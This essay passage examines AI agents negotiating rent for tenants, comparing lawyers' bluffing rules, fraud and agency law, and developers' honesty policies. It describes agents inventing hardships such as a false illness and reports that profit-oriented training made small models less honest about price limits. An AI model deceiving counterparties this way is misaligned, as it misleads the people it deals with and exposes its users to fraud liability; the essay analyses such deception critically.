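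The official comment on the rule allows some bluffing. By convention, negotiators don't usually take what a party says it would accept as a statement of fact. If a client would pay €1,000, the lawyer can usually say that the client won't go above €900. But the association's ethics committee said in 2006 that an employer's lawyer could not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing it would cost $20. That statement resembles a claim of need because it exaggerates how much a concession would hurt the employer.

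An invented illness is clearly a false statement of fact, and landlords don't expect one as a normal part of haggling. Whether an inflated deadline is also a false statement depends more on the wording. Suppose the tenant has three weeks left on her lease, and the landlord gives priority to people who must move sooner. "My lease ends on Friday" would be a false statement of fact, like the illness. "I'd like to settle this by Friday" states only a wish, which the landlord can discount like any other bargaining position.

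| What the agent says | US lawyers' rule | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| "She is seriously ill," when she is well | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Her lease ends on Friday," when it has three weeks left | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "She won't pay more than €900," when she would pay €1,000 | Usually allowed | Probably forbidden |
| "I can't discuss her limit" | Allowed | Allowed |

"She can't afford more than €900" may simply state a price limit, but a landlord could reasonably take it as information about her income. Claims of need often have this double meaning, which makes the lawyers' distinction harder to apply to them than to prices.

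A tenant who isn't a lawyer does not have to follow Rule 4.1, but she can still be liable for fraud. Under the usual American test for fraudulent misrepresentation, the landlord must show that she made a false statement, knew it was false or knew she had no basis for it, and meant the landlord to act on it. The landlord must also have been justified in relying on it and have lost money as a result. If her false claim of illness lowered the rent from €1,000 to €900 a month for a year, and someone else would have paid the full price, the landlord lost €1,200. A landlord who would have settled for €900 anyway has no such loss, and few landlords would go to court in either case.

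Courts don't excuse every lie in a negotiation. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord told a tenant that someone else was offering a much higher rent, and the tenant signed a new lease at that rent. The offer did not exist, and the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the tenant's fraud claim.

Silence can also mislead when circumstances change. In *Virzi v. Grand Trunk Warehouse* (1983), a federal court in Michigan set aside a settlement because the lawyer for an injured man had not told the other side that the man had died. Similarly, if an agent truthfully says that the tenant it represents is ill, and she recovers before the landlord signs, the agent should correct the claim.

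### Who answers for an agent's words

A tenant who tells her agent to claim a false illness is in the same legal position as one who lies to the landlord herself. Lying to an honest agent doesn't protect her either, because she meant the agent to repeat the lie.

Judges have had more trouble with principals who know the truth and don't mention it. In the English case *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a house knew there was a brothel next door. The owner's agent, who did not know, assured a prospective tenant that there was nothing objectionable about the house. The court found no fraud, since the agent believed the statement and the owner had not authorised it. Later judges accepted that an owner commits fraud by deliberately keeping an agent ignorant so that the agent will make a false statement. A tenant who hides her savings from her AI agent before sending it to plead poverty could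 be accused of the same fraud.

The law is less clear about who is liable for a hardship that the agent invented. Employers are generally liable for fraud that employees commit while dealing with others on their behalf, even if the employer knew nothing about it. But this rule requires the employee to have committed fraud, and a program can't commit fraud because it isn't a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The tenant therefore can't shift the blame to her agent, but the landlord may have to prove that she knew about the lie or was reckless. The landlord wouldn't have to prove this if the tenant's employee had told the lie.

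Courts have begun to examine what the people behind a program knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what a programmer knew when he wrote trading software that always responded in the same way to the same inputs. This approach is difficult to apply to a language model, because neither its developer nor its user may have foreseen the particular hardship it would invent.

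A landlord may not need to prove fraud. American courts can generally cancel a contract that someone entered because of an important false statement, even if the statement was an honest mistake. In some cases they can also award damages for carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But an airline owes its customers a duty of care that two people negotiating rent may not owe each other.

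Once a tenant reads the transcript and discovers the invented illness, her position is weaker. If she keeps quiet so that the landlord will still sign at the lower rent, she is knowingly taking advantage of a false statement made on her behalf. An agent should therefore report what it said as well as the price it got.

*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an article in the legal trade press, discusses whether responsibility lies with the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote its instructions. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously, but the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they would be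 little help to a landlord because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not lost rent.

The signed document that Anthropic reportedly considered could make these disputes easier to settle. If it listed the facts the tenant vouched for, but not the illness, she would have evidence that her agent invented it. The document might also discourage lying, since people in the die-roll experiments were far more honest when they had to spell out what the program should report than when they set a goal. But those experiments did not test signatures, and a tenant who signed a vague instruction to get the best possible deal would have spelled out very little.

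### How strict the rule should be

When one model speaks for many people, its lies damage the credibility of truthful claimants far more than a single person's lies would. Suppose it represents 1,000 tenants, of whom 100 are seriously ill, and it invents an illness for 5% of the others. That adds 45 false claims to the 100 true ones, so almost a third of its claims of illness are false. Landlords who learn this will discount all of them, including the true ones.

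Ruthlessness may not help an agent much anyway. In Project Swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. He found that using Anthropic's powerful Opus model instead of its cheapest, Haiku, made six times as much difference. This is only indirect evidence about lying, because an agent can be ruthless without saying anything false, and a false claim of hardship might achieve more than general toughness.

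The case for allowing ordinary bluffs is that experienced negotiators expect them. If everyone knows that "she won't pay more than €900" is an opening position, nobody is deceived. A user whose agent can't say it may also do worse against an agent that can. This could matter most to people with little money. Vaccaro says that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that the gap between them and richer people could also widen if the best agents go mainly to the people with the most resources. A strict rule against bluffing would add to that gap if richer people could pay for agents that don't follow it.

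But a bluff about a limit is useful mainly when the other side at least partly believes it. The tenant gains nothing from claiming a €900 limit if the landlord ignores the claim, and if the landlord believes it, the landlord has been deceived. Her agent can protect her almost as well by offering €850 and declining, as it always does, to say how high it would go.

An agent can withhold information in this way and still be strictly honest, so a developer can forbid false statements without requiring agents to disclose everything. A narrower ban that allowed bluffs about price but not about illness would match the lawyers' rule more closely, but it would depend on the model not lying about illness under pressure. Training small models for profit made them less honest about price limits, so developers should test whether that dishonesty spreads to claims of hardship.

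The argument for bluffing doesn't apply at all to an agent that asks a food bank for help, because nobody there is haggling.
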